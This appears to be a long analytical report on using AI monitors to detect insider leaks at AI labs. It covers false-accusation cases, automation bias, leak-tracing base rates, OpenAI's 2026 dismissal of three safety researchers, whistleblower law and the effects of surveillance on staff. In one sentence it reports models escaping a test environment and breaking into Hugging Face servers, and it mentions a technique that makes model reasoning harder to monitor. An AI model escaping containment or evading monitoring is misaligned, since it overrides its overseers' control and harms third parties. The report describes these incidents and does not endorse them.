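The raw records can be wrong too. Google's badge log showed Linwei Ding in his US office while he was in China. Britain's Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. Bugs in Horizon could create such shortfalls. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon. An investigator therefore needs to check how a record was created as well as what it contains.

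The next step is to list the innocent ways someone could have left the same traces, then look for evidence of each. For a large download at 2 a.m., that means checking the training schedule and asking the project lead. This step fails when the investigator looks only for more signs of guilt, or when the innocent explanation depends on a conversation that nobody recorded.

An interview can miss a real threat, as when Ding's interviewer believed him and closed the case. It can also lead an innocent person to confess. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had students type on a computer and warned them not to touch one key because it would crash the machine. The computer then crashed, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, but 69 per cent signed a confession. Everyone signed in the group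 that had typed fast and heard a false witness say she saw them press the key.

A monitor's printout that reports high confidence could have the same effect as that witness. The students had little to lose by signing, so an employee who faces dismissal would probably resist more. Still, it makes sense for the interviewer to begin with open questions and hold back the monitor's verdict. If the interviewer asks Chris about that afternoon, he might mention the odd phone call before anyone tells him what he is supposed to have done.

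Someone other than the investigator should then decide whether the employee broke a rule and, if so, record which one and on what evidence. That person needs to see the evidence itself, because they cannot check the monitor's summary without it. They also should not be someone the employee has criticised, since they would have a reason to want a particular answer. If the lab suspects a theft is in progress, it can lock the account within minutes and decide about the employee later.

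An appeal is useful only if the employee knows the allegation and the person hearing the appeal can look at the records. Dismissed staff usually lose access to their email the same day, including any messages that might clear them. The lab therefore has to preserve those messages and search them at the employee's request.

### Automation bias

All five steps depend on people being willing to disagree with the monitor. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of checking for oneself.

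Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), using a simple flight simulator. All the students had gauges that were always right, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the problems it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 per cent of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

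In a follow-up study in 2000, Skitka's team found that two-person crews made these mistakes as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction but no better at noticing what the aid had missed.

Those were students, but experts do it too. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

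| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A lab that gives its alerts to junior analysts should expect them to overrule the monitor less often than senior analysts would.

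A language model's written reasons may make this worse. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was correct. A monitor's fluent page about Chris could be more persuasive than an anomaly score without being more accurate.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. People followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. The civil servants took part shortly after a national scandal over benefits and algorithms, which may have made them wary. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that people defer to confident advice from anyone. In that case, replacing the monitor with a human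 expert wouldn't fix the problem.

None of these people were investigating a colleague, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a lab's security team. A lab can measure it by mixing in alerts about staff it knows to be innocent and counting how many its analysts clear. It can also try to reduce the effect by having analysts record their own view before they see the AI's verdict. Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested similar measures in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, although users liked them less.

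### Michigan's benefit-fraud system

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency left out most of the steps between an alert and an accusation when it began using software called MiDAS in October 2013 to look for people who had claimed unemployment benefit dishonestly. The software compared what claimants and employers had reported. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked among other things whether they had intentionally given false information. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, the software could find them guilty of fraud without anyone at the agency looking at the case.

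Many of the mismatches had innocent causes. The software sometimes spread a person's wages evenly across three months, so someone who had lost a job halfway through appeared to have been earning while on benefits. Many people never saw the questionnaire, because the agency sent it to an online account they had stopped using.

The state demanded the money back with interest, plus a fine of up to four times the amount, and took it from wages and tax refunds. People had 30 days to appeal, but some first learned of the accusation when the state took their money, after the deadline had passed.

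The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015 and published the results in 2017:

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes roughly 44,000 wrong findings, or 70 per cent of the total. An earlier review of 22,427 of the software-only cases found an error rate of 93 per cent. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that people could sue the state for damages over its handling of their cases, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

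The second row matters more to a frontier lab, which will presumably promise that a human reviews every alert. Michigan's human-assisted findings were wrong 44 per cent of the time, about half as often as the automatic ones. Staff may have handled different kinds of case, though, so the gap may not measure how much the humans helped. "Some human involvement" could also mean only that an employee clicked "approve".

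Unlike Michigan, a lab would have dozens of alerts a month instead of thousands, and it can ask the person about an alert face to face. But it could repeat Michigan's basic errors of treating a discrepancy as dishonesty and silence as an admission.

### Tracing a leak from a published article

A leak investigation often starts with a news article rather than an alert. The article reveals something internal, and the company tries to find out who told the journalist.

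OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a custom version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a report in The Information, the team gives the tool the text of a published article. The tool can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for files or channels that contain the published information. It then reports who had access to them and suggests possible sources of the leak.

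The report relies on one unnamed person. It's unclear whether the tool has ever caught anyone, and OpenAI has not explained how this version of ChatGPT differs from others. The Decoder suggests a link to an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI engineers have presented publicly, which can also search Slack and company documents, but this is a guess. There are no published figures for how often the tool names the wrong person. It may only list files and the people who read them, or it may rank those people by how likely they are to be the source, which would be much closer to an accusation.

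Finding the right document narrows the search, but most of the people who read it are innocent. Suppose 200 people read it, including the leaker, and the tool compares the article's wording with each reader's own messages. Suppose also that the leaker is certain to match, and that 5 per cent of the innocent readers would match by chance.

Of the 199 innocent readers, about ten match. The leaker makes eleven, so someone who matches has only about a 9 per cent chance of being the leaker. With n readers and a chance-match rate of m, the formula is:

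chance that a matching reader is the leaker = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × m)

| People who read the document | Innocent readers who match | Chance that a matching reader is the leaker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 69% |
| 50 | 2.45 | 29% |
| 200 | 9.95 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 49.95 | 2% |

The prosecutor's fallacy, a form of the base-rate fallacy, is the mistake of concluding that because only 5 per cent of innocent people would match, someone who matches is 95 per cent likely to be guilty.

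The assumptions also favour the tool. The leaker may not be one of the 200 readers, because people hear about documents in meetings, over lunch or from an AI assistant's summary. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the leaker is someone else, the chance that a matched reader is the leaker is about 7 per cent. And colleagues pick up each other's phrases, so the ten innocent matches may all come from the leaker's team, which would make the pattern look more meaningful than it is.

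A second clue would help, as long as it is independent of the first. Suppose the leaker certainly contacted someone outside the company that week, and 10 per cent of innocent readers did too. On average, only one innocent reader in the group would then match on both clues, and the chance that anyone who matches on both is the leaker rises to 50 per cent. But if the document is about safety testing, many of the people whose wording matches will have jobs that involve talking to outside testers. If half of the innocent readers in the group had outside contact that week, the chance falls to about 17 per cent.

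### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Those last figures are invented, but the situation is plausible. Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom dealt with outside safety organisations as part of their work.

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang were all overseers. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, during its investigation of an incident in July. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni worked on keeping models' written reasoning readable enough for humans to monitor, and was trying to get several companies to commit to this. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

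The investigation reportedly began with a 1 September article in The Information, which described a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that was said to make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source. That month OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

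OpenAI suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that the company found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with him.

OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. In its first statement, quoted in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material* (Riley, 2026), the company said they had gone "outside established company procedures" and broken the trust the work depends on. It also said that safety teams see internal information that requires deep trust, and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. Forlini reports that the company described a number of violations and did not link the dismissals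 to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

After the researchers published their side, OpenAI replied that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had disclosed. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) has the fullest version of its denial, quoting the company as saying that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it wanted to end such work.

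**The researchers' account.** Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny being the source for The Information. They say the article hurt their own efforts to limit models that humans can't monitor, so they had no reason to leak it. They believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs called for. Each of them has also described the reason OpenAI gave:

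| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing the policies for an unprecedented investigation |
| Wang | Access to an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, IT failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported opening a sensitive email by accident within minutes |
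| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |

Balesni's account of the reason comes from a quotation in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by whistleblower advocates who side with the researchers. Balesni has also said he believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

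The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Outsiders have a general charge from OpenAI and a specific denial, but OpenAI hasn't published the specific violations. It may have decent reasons for withholding them, since the details could reveal the information it wants to protect or expose it to a lawsuit.

Both accounts could also be partly true. People can honestly believe that they are following the rules and still break them, particularly when the rules are changing. OpenAI should have IT tickets that would show whether Wang asked to lose access before she opened the email, and its policies from last summer would show what Korbak was allowed to tell METR. Disappearing messages can hide a leak, but they are weaker evidence than they sound because security-minded people use them routinely. Once the messages are gone, neither side can prove what they contained.

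This investigation reportedly began as a search for The Information's source, but OpenAI's public charge is the broader one of mishandling information. Anyone who searches the phones and mailboxes of people who regularly talk to outsiders has a good chance of finding some breach of policy, whether or not they find the leaker. The breach may still be important, but it is weak evidence that the original suspicion was right.

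The researchers also object to how OpenAI dismissed them. Korbak says he heard the reason in a meeting, never in writing, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. The three also mention rumours about a board-level memo and say OpenAI never raised this with them. If so, they had no chance to answer that allegation, though it's unclear whether it played any part in the decision. They also say the dismissals have frightened their former colleagues.

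Neither the researchers' letter nor Free Press Journal's summary of the Journal's reporting mentions OpenAI using AI to investigate the researchers. The summary describes meetings and phone checks. The leak-tracing tool is supposed to work on published articles about internal technology, so it would have been an obvious thing to try. But that is speculation, and the case can't count as evidence that the tool works or that it accuses the wrong people.

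OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks. According to Riley, Aschenbrenner later said he was dismissed for sharing a safety document with outside researchers. Free Press Journal reports that he called it a harmless brainstorming document. As in 2026, much of the disagreement was about whether the material was sensitive.

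### Which disclosures the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law shields from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends mostly on what it is about and who receives it.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law closest to the subject. It protects frontier-lab employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has broken SB 53. The law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

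California already protected employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. SB 53 extends protection to reports of extremely dangerous conduct by a lab, even if no law forbids it. It also requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel for such reports. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the lab has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

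US securities law covers a different kind of wrongdoing, such as misleading investors about a product's safety. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report possible violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that it doesn't protect those who report only inside their company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. An SEC rule bars anyone, including private companies, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the SEC.

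The main US labour law, the National Labor Relations Act, protects employees other than supervisors when they act together over pay and working conditions. The Act probably covers a group complaint about exhausting hours before a model launch, but it may not cover a complaint that the model endangers the public.

In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, including, since August 2026, the AI Act. It is broader than SB 53 in that it also protects workers who go public if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public.

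| Law | What the report has to concern | Who can receive it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate or fix the problem |
| Dodd-Frank | Possible breaches of securities law | The SEC |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Fraud, or breaches of SEC rules | Managers, federal agencies, Congress |
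| National Labor Relations Act | Pay and working conditions | Colleagues, unions and, in many cases, the press |
| EU directive | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities and sometimes the public |

The SB 53 row does not list outside safety organisations. So even if the researchers' account is accurate, their conversations with METR or Greenblatt would probably not count as protected disclosures under that law, though concerns they raised with managers might. A court would have to look at what they said and to whom.

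US law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. A lab employee can therefore be within their rights even when they hand over the company's most valuable documents in this way.

The federal proposal closest to SB 53 is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with members of both parties in May 2025. As introduced, it would protect staff and contractors who report AI security weaknesses or violations to regulators, Congress or their own managers. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first.

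On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the three dismissals. Constantin reports that they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave him until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions. The request for a promise suggests they doubted that existing law would prevent such dismissals. Like such a promise, the White House's September accord with AI companies is voluntary. Koch argues that OpenAI violated the spirit of the accord within two days, by agreeing to outside evaluation and then dismissing people for allegedly sharing information with evaluators. OpenAI rejects that description of why it dismissed them.

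### Why a leak monitor also finds whistleblowers

Suppose an employee downloads safety-test results from outside their own project, complains about management on Slack and sends the files to an unfamiliar address. A monitor should flag this because a thief might do it, but so might someone about to report a danger to California's attorney general. The download and the complaint don't distinguish the two cases. The recipient's address may help, but many whistleblowers go to a lawyer first, and a private lawyer's address looks like any other.

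The legal tests also depend on facts that logs rarely contain. Under SB 53, the test is whether the employee had reasonable cause to believe there was a danger. Someone has to understand the safety results to judge whether the fear was sensible. A monitor that looks for confidential material leaving the lab can raise an alert without making that judgment.

If a lab labels every past disclosure of confidential material as a leak, training on those labels can teach a monitor to flag legally protected disclosures too. Suppose that over a year three employees sell secrets and three make protected disclosures, and the monitor flags an average of 90 per cent of each group. The lab would measure a recall of 90 per cent on "leaks", but half of the people it counted as correctly flagged would be whistleblowers, and a more accurate leak detector would flag more of them.

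Anonymous channels have the same weakness. An employee can leave their name off a report, but a tool that matches wording and access records can suggest who wrote it. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, had the bank's security staff try to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblower letter. British regulators fined Staley about £640,000, and New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million. The search took time and outside help and didn't find the author, but a language model with access to everyone's messages could make a similar attempt in minutes.

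A lab could send alerts that might involve a protected disclosure to an outside lawyer before security staff or the person's managers learn the name. Having the monitor ignore anyone who contacts a regulator or a lawyer wouldn't work, because a thief could copy in a lawyer as cover. The outside lawyer would sometimes misjudge an alert, and a real theft could continue during the review unless the lab can block the transfer without identifying the sender to management. But if the managers learn the name first, the lab may later struggle to prove that the disclosure didn't affect how they treated the person.

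## What monitoring does to morale and to candour about safety

A monitor also affects the people it never flags, because they know it reads their records. Resentful staff may put in less effort or break more rules, and nervous staff may stop telling the lab about dangers they have noticed. Researchers have studied resentment of monitoring for decades, mostly in call centres and psychology experiments, but there is much less evidence about whether monitoring stops staff from reporting dangers.

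### Stress, satisfaction and performance

Two meta-analyses have pooled earlier studies of electronic monitoring at work. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people, and *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70. Their samples probably overlap a good deal, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings.

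Both teams report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.05 (−0.01 to 0.12) | −0.01 (−0.06 to 0.03) |
| Stress | 0.19 (0.15 to 0.23) | 0.11 (0.05 to 0.17) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.08) | −0.10 (−0.16 to −0.04) |
| Feeling that privacy is invaded | 0.34 (0.04 to 0.64) | – |
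| Misconduct at work | – | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.16) |

Most of these effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff and the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction is −0.10. A randomly chosen monitored employee would then be less satisfied than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. For the larger of the two stress figures, the monitored employee would be more stressed about 61 per cent of the time. The privacy figure is the largest in the table, but it is based on only four samples.

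Neither team found a clear gain in overall performance, though gains do occur in some workplaces. *The Invisible Eye?* found that shorter gaps between assessments in call centres were associated with better call quality.

Laboratory experiments may understate how much stress monitoring causes. Siegel and colleagues found no link between monitoring and stress in the laboratory but a correlation of 0.16 in real workplaces. The difference isn't surprising, since one laboratory experiment had undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But most of the workplace studies compare people already in different jobs, and stressful employers may also be more likely to monitor their staff. The same problem affects a 2024 survey of more than 3,500 Canadian workers, described in Scientific American, in which those who felt watched reported more stress and less autonomy.

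### Do monitored workers break more rules?

Monitoring is associated with slightly more staff misconduct, such as loafing and wasting the employer's resources, though employers often use it to reduce misconduct. The correlation is 0.09, pooled from 11 samples with 2,815 people. Workers or their colleagues reported the misconduct, and only one of the studies took place in a laboratory.

The best-known work on this is *Stripped of Agency* (2021), one of the studies in that pool. Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed about 100 US employees. Fortune (2022) reports that the monitored ones were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property and steal office equipment. This could be because employers monitor people more closely where rule-breaking is already common. So the team gave about 200 other employees a set of tasks with a chance to cheat, and told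 half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more.

That is fairly good evidence that monitoring can cause dishonesty, at least in a short task with low stakes. It is much weaker evidence about stealing model weights, because taking a longer lunch in response to keystroke monitoring is very different from selling secrets to a foreign government.

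Even if monitoring did provoke some thefts, it could still prevent more than it caused. Let s be the share of otherwise successful thefts that the monitor stops. If monitoring raises the number of attempts by a fraction x, successful thefts stay level when (1 + x)(1 − s) = 1, so the break-even rise is:

x = s / (1 − s)

A monitor that stops 60 per cent of attempted thefts would have to increase attempts by 150 per cent before more thefts succeeded than with no monitor. For one that stops only 10 per cent, an increase of just over 11 per cent would be enough. The risk that monitoring provokes theft is therefore a serious objection to a weak monitor but probably not to a good one.

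### Reactions to AI monitors

Most of the pooled studies concern older tools, and half of those that Siegel and colleagues used date from 2009 or earlier. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, tested whether people mind an AI monitor more than a human one. In two experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, groups on a video call came up with ideas for a theme park. The experimenters told some groups that an AI system was monitoring and evaluating them, and others that a research assistant was. The "AI" was just a Zoom account. Partway through, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each participant then worked alone on a second list.

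| | "AI" monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Criticised the monitoring, first experiment | 31% | 7% |
| Criticised the monitoring, second experiment | 12% | 0% |
| Ideas per person, first experiment | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Ideas per person, second experiment | 6.2 | 7.7 |

In two experiments, people under the supposed AI monitor produced 20 to 27 per cent fewer ideas than people under the human monitor. That is a large difference, and generating ideas is a bit closer to research than answering phones is. But neither experiment included an unmonitored group, so the results don't show how much either monitor reduced output. In another of the four experiments, 107 people recalled being monitored by AI and by a person. They reported a stronger desire to resist the AI (3.5 on a seven-point scale) than the person (2.9).

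Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025), in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, got a different result. The 244 participants who played workers, nearly all students, moved sliders on a screen for money. Either a human manager or an algorithm could impose a minimum score, below which the worker earned nothing. Human control raised performance, while algorithmic control made no clear difference. Human control also damaged trust, measured by whether workers sent the manager any money in a later game.

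The two sets of results may be compatible. In the slider experiment the algorithm only switched a rule on or off, while the supposed AI in the theme-park experiments judged people's work inadequate. An insider-threat monitor also judges people, so the theme-park result seems more relevant.

Having humans review the alerts may do little to make an AI monitor more acceptable. *Let Me Check on You* (Nikolova, 2026) tested a similar arrangement with a representative sample of 2,172 Dutch adults. Each read about a workplace that was introducing human safety supervisors, AI monitoring or both. Expected job satisfaction was 0.15 standard deviations lower with AI monitoring alone than with human supervisors alone, and 0.12 lower with both. Respondents thought the AI systems would work just as well but would be less respectful of privacy and dignity.

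These were reactions to an imaginary workplace, and the effects are small. Still, adding human review hardly improved people's reactions, even though the monitoring was meant to prevent accidents, which most people would support. Human review may be essential for catching the monitor's mistakes, but a lab shouldn't expect it to win staff over.

Chu and Chu surveyed 482 managers at Chinese manufacturers in three waves for *When resilience backfires* (2026). Managers who reported more AI surveillance also reported less autonomy and more distress, and the link between surveillance and distress was stronger among more resilient managers. Chu and Chu suggest that resilient people treat surveillance as a challenge and put extra pressure on themselves. The findings are only correlational, but they are a reason not to assume that tough, ambitious staff will be fine under monitoring.

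### Why people object and what might help

Thiel's team attributes the extra rule-breaking to a lost sense of responsibility. Monitored employees were more likely to say that whoever ran the surveillance was responsible for what employees did. In effect, people stop policing themselves when they think somebody else is doing it. That would do a frontier lab more harm than good, because the lab can't record everything and depends on staff being careful in conversations that leave no trace.

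Schlund and Zitek found that lower perceived autonomy could also explain the extra criticism of the AI monitor, though not the fall in ideas. People may also resist monitoring because they expect software to misread them. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, surveyed 435 online workers and argued that being judged out of context is an overlooked cause of resistance. For example, a researcher who copies files at 3 a.m. for a good reason has cause to worry that the software will misread it.

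Thiel and colleagues found that monitoring did less damage when employees felt their employer treated them fairly. In *Effects of Computer Surveillance on Perceptions of Privacy and Procedural Justice* (2001), Bradley Alge found that people thought monitoring fairer and less invasive when it covered only job-related activity and when they had a say in how it worked.

This suggests several things a lab could try, although the evidence for them is uneven:

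| Measure | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Telling staff what the monitor reads | Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was more open, but stress rose anyway |
| Giving a purpose | Mixed |
| Keeping the scope narrow | Ravid and colleagues found better attitudes where monitoring was less invasive; Alge's experiments agree |
| Letting staff contest an alert | Indirect, from studies of fairness and of having a say |

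Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre. Participants felt less autonomy when monitored by an algorithm than by a person if the monitoring was meant to evaluate them, but not if it was meant to help them improve. A lab can't honestly tell its staff that an insider-threat system is there to help them improve, because its purpose is to catch thieves.

Ravid and colleagues put monitoring to prevent losses in the same category as monitoring to judge performance, and that category had a correlation of −0.20 with workers' attitudes. Monitoring for safety or record-keeping had a correlation of 0.05, though from only three samples. An insider-threat monitor could arguably fit either category. Monitoring with no stated purpose had the most negative correlation, −0.27, but that figure also comes from only three samples and its confidence interval includes zero. Siegel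 and colleagues found no reliable difference between stating a purpose and giving none.

Narrow scope probably matters most when the monitor reads messages. *Monitoring what and how* (Jeske and Santuzzi, 2015) reports a survey of 190 student workers in which close monitoring through cameras, data entry, and chat and phone recording was associated with lower job satisfaction and less attachment to the employer.

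### Positive deterrence

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute have suggested reducing employees' motive to harm their organisation, as well as their opportunity, by treating them well. They call this positive deterrence. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues looked at job engagement, connections with colleagues and perceived organisational support, which is staff's belief that their employer values them and cares about their wellbeing.

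One study examined a few past insider cases, then surveyed people who handled insider threats at about two dozen organisations. Organisations that seemed more supportive of their staff reported less insider misconduct, and the link was clearer for support than for staff engagement or connections at work.

This doesn't show that support prevents misconduct. The sample was tiny, and the same person at each organisation described both its treatment of staff and its incidents. The incidents could also have led to the worse treatment, because a company that has just caught a thief may start treating everyone with suspicion. Or a well-run company might have both happier staff and better security. Moore and colleagues called the work exploratory.

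Better evidence of cause comes from *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Jerald Greenberg, 1990), which followed three factories belonging to one company. Two of them temporarily cut pay by 15 per cent. Theft rose in both, but less in the one where managers explained the cut thoroughly and with some sympathy. The study covered only three factories, and stealing tools is different from stealing model weights. But it suggests that how an employer treats people, including something as easy as explaining a decision, can change how much they steal.

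Positive deterrence is unlikely to stop a spy who joined the lab to steal from it, or an employee whose family a government has threatened. It could plausibly help with people like the disgruntled employees in many insider case files. It also avoids the harm that false alarms cause, since a manager can deal with a grievance without accusing anyone.

### Surveillance and lawful speech

Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people avoid lawful speech or reading because they fear the consequences. Jon Penney, in *Chilling Effects* (2016), counted visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. After newspapers revealed the extent of US government surveillance in June 2013, visits fell by roughly 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the calculation. Reading an encyclopaedia is legal, so the fall is good evidence that surveillance deters innocent behaviour as well as crime. However,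 the study measured only what people read, and other events could have contributed to the fall.

The effect of monitoring on speech is harder to measure. In a 2013 survey by PEN, a writers' organisation, 16 per cent of about 520 American writers said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. Those who replied may have cared more about the issue than those who didn't.

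For *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff ran an experiment with 255 people. She reminded some of them that the government monitors online activity, then showed everyone an invented Facebook post about US air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to voice an opinion they thought was unpopular, mainly if they believed the surveillance was justified. If the same happens at a lab, the staff who accept the monitor most readily could be the most likely to stop voicing unpopular opinions.

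People at work also hide useful things. In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein describes a Chinese phone factory where workers had found faster ways to do their jobs but went back to the official methods when managers could see them. When the factory put curtains around some production lines, their output rose by 10 to 15 per cent. The workers were doing nothing wrong but didn't want to explain themselves to everyone who walked past.

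Safety concerns often start as half-formed thoughts. A researcher who has no proof yet might message a colleague that an evaluation looks rigged. If the researcher expects a model to read the message, and perhaps to link it to a later leak, they may wait for stronger evidence or never mention the concern.

Monitoring would do most to keep a problem from being reported when few people know about it. Suppose each person who knows has a 50 per cent chance of speaking up, and monitoring reduces this to 30 per cent. If five people know and decide independently, the chance that at least one speaks up falls from 97 to 83 per cent. If only two know, it falls from 75 to 51 per cent. These figures are invented. However, labs are restricting sensitive projects to smaller groups, so more problems could be known to only a few people. Fear also spreads between colleagues, which would make silence more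 likely than calculated here.

### What lab staff have said

No study seems to have measured whether lab employees raise fewer safety concerns after their employer starts monitoring them. The evidence consists of letters, interviews and a few cases, mostly about fear of retaliation in general.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI risks. Some signatories said they feared retaliation, and six signed anonymously. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection for AI workers, heard similar worries in interviews with insiders. In *Call on AI Companies*, it reports that many didn't know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One said of the procedures, "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected someone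 who reported a concern to face subtle consequences rather than be fired.

The accounts staff have given to a whistleblowing charity are good evidence that some of them are afraid, because people know their own fears. They are weaker evidence of how common the fear is, since people who speak to such a charity are unlikely to be typical. They also don't show that staff who spoke up would face retaliation. The same caution applies to the claim by the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI's account of the dismissals neither confirms that claim nor rules it out.

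However, Korbak and colleagues also mention in the same letter that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Many staff were evidently willing to take a position together even though the company reportedly already had an AI tool for tracing leaks. But the petition came before the dismissals, and signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is safer than reporting a problem alone.

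AIWI has set up an anonymous survey that may provide better evidence. It asks staff at six frontier labs about barriers to speaking up, and AIWI plans to publish a report. AIWI sensibly advises people to take part on a personal device and a private network. A lab would have difficulty surveying its own staff about their fear of monitoring, because they would be answering on monitored laptops.

Some of the distrust has little to do with AI. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticises OpenAI for running its reporting channels through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI expanded its policy on raising concerns in January 2026, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. A good policy should help, but staff also have to believe that a monitor won't reveal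 who raised a concern.

### The case for monitoring anyway

A lab could reasonably answer that most of the measured effects on morale are small. Deadlines and reorganisations also cause stress, and few employers would give up an important safeguard over a correlation of 0.11.

People in secret work also accept far more intrusion than this. By 2021 the US Defense Department had enrolled more than three million people in continuous vetting, which automatically checks sources such as criminal and financial records. They agree to it because the job requires it and because they can see why. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite experiments that support the second reason, in which the hidden drawbacks of monitoring disappeared when people considered it legitimate.

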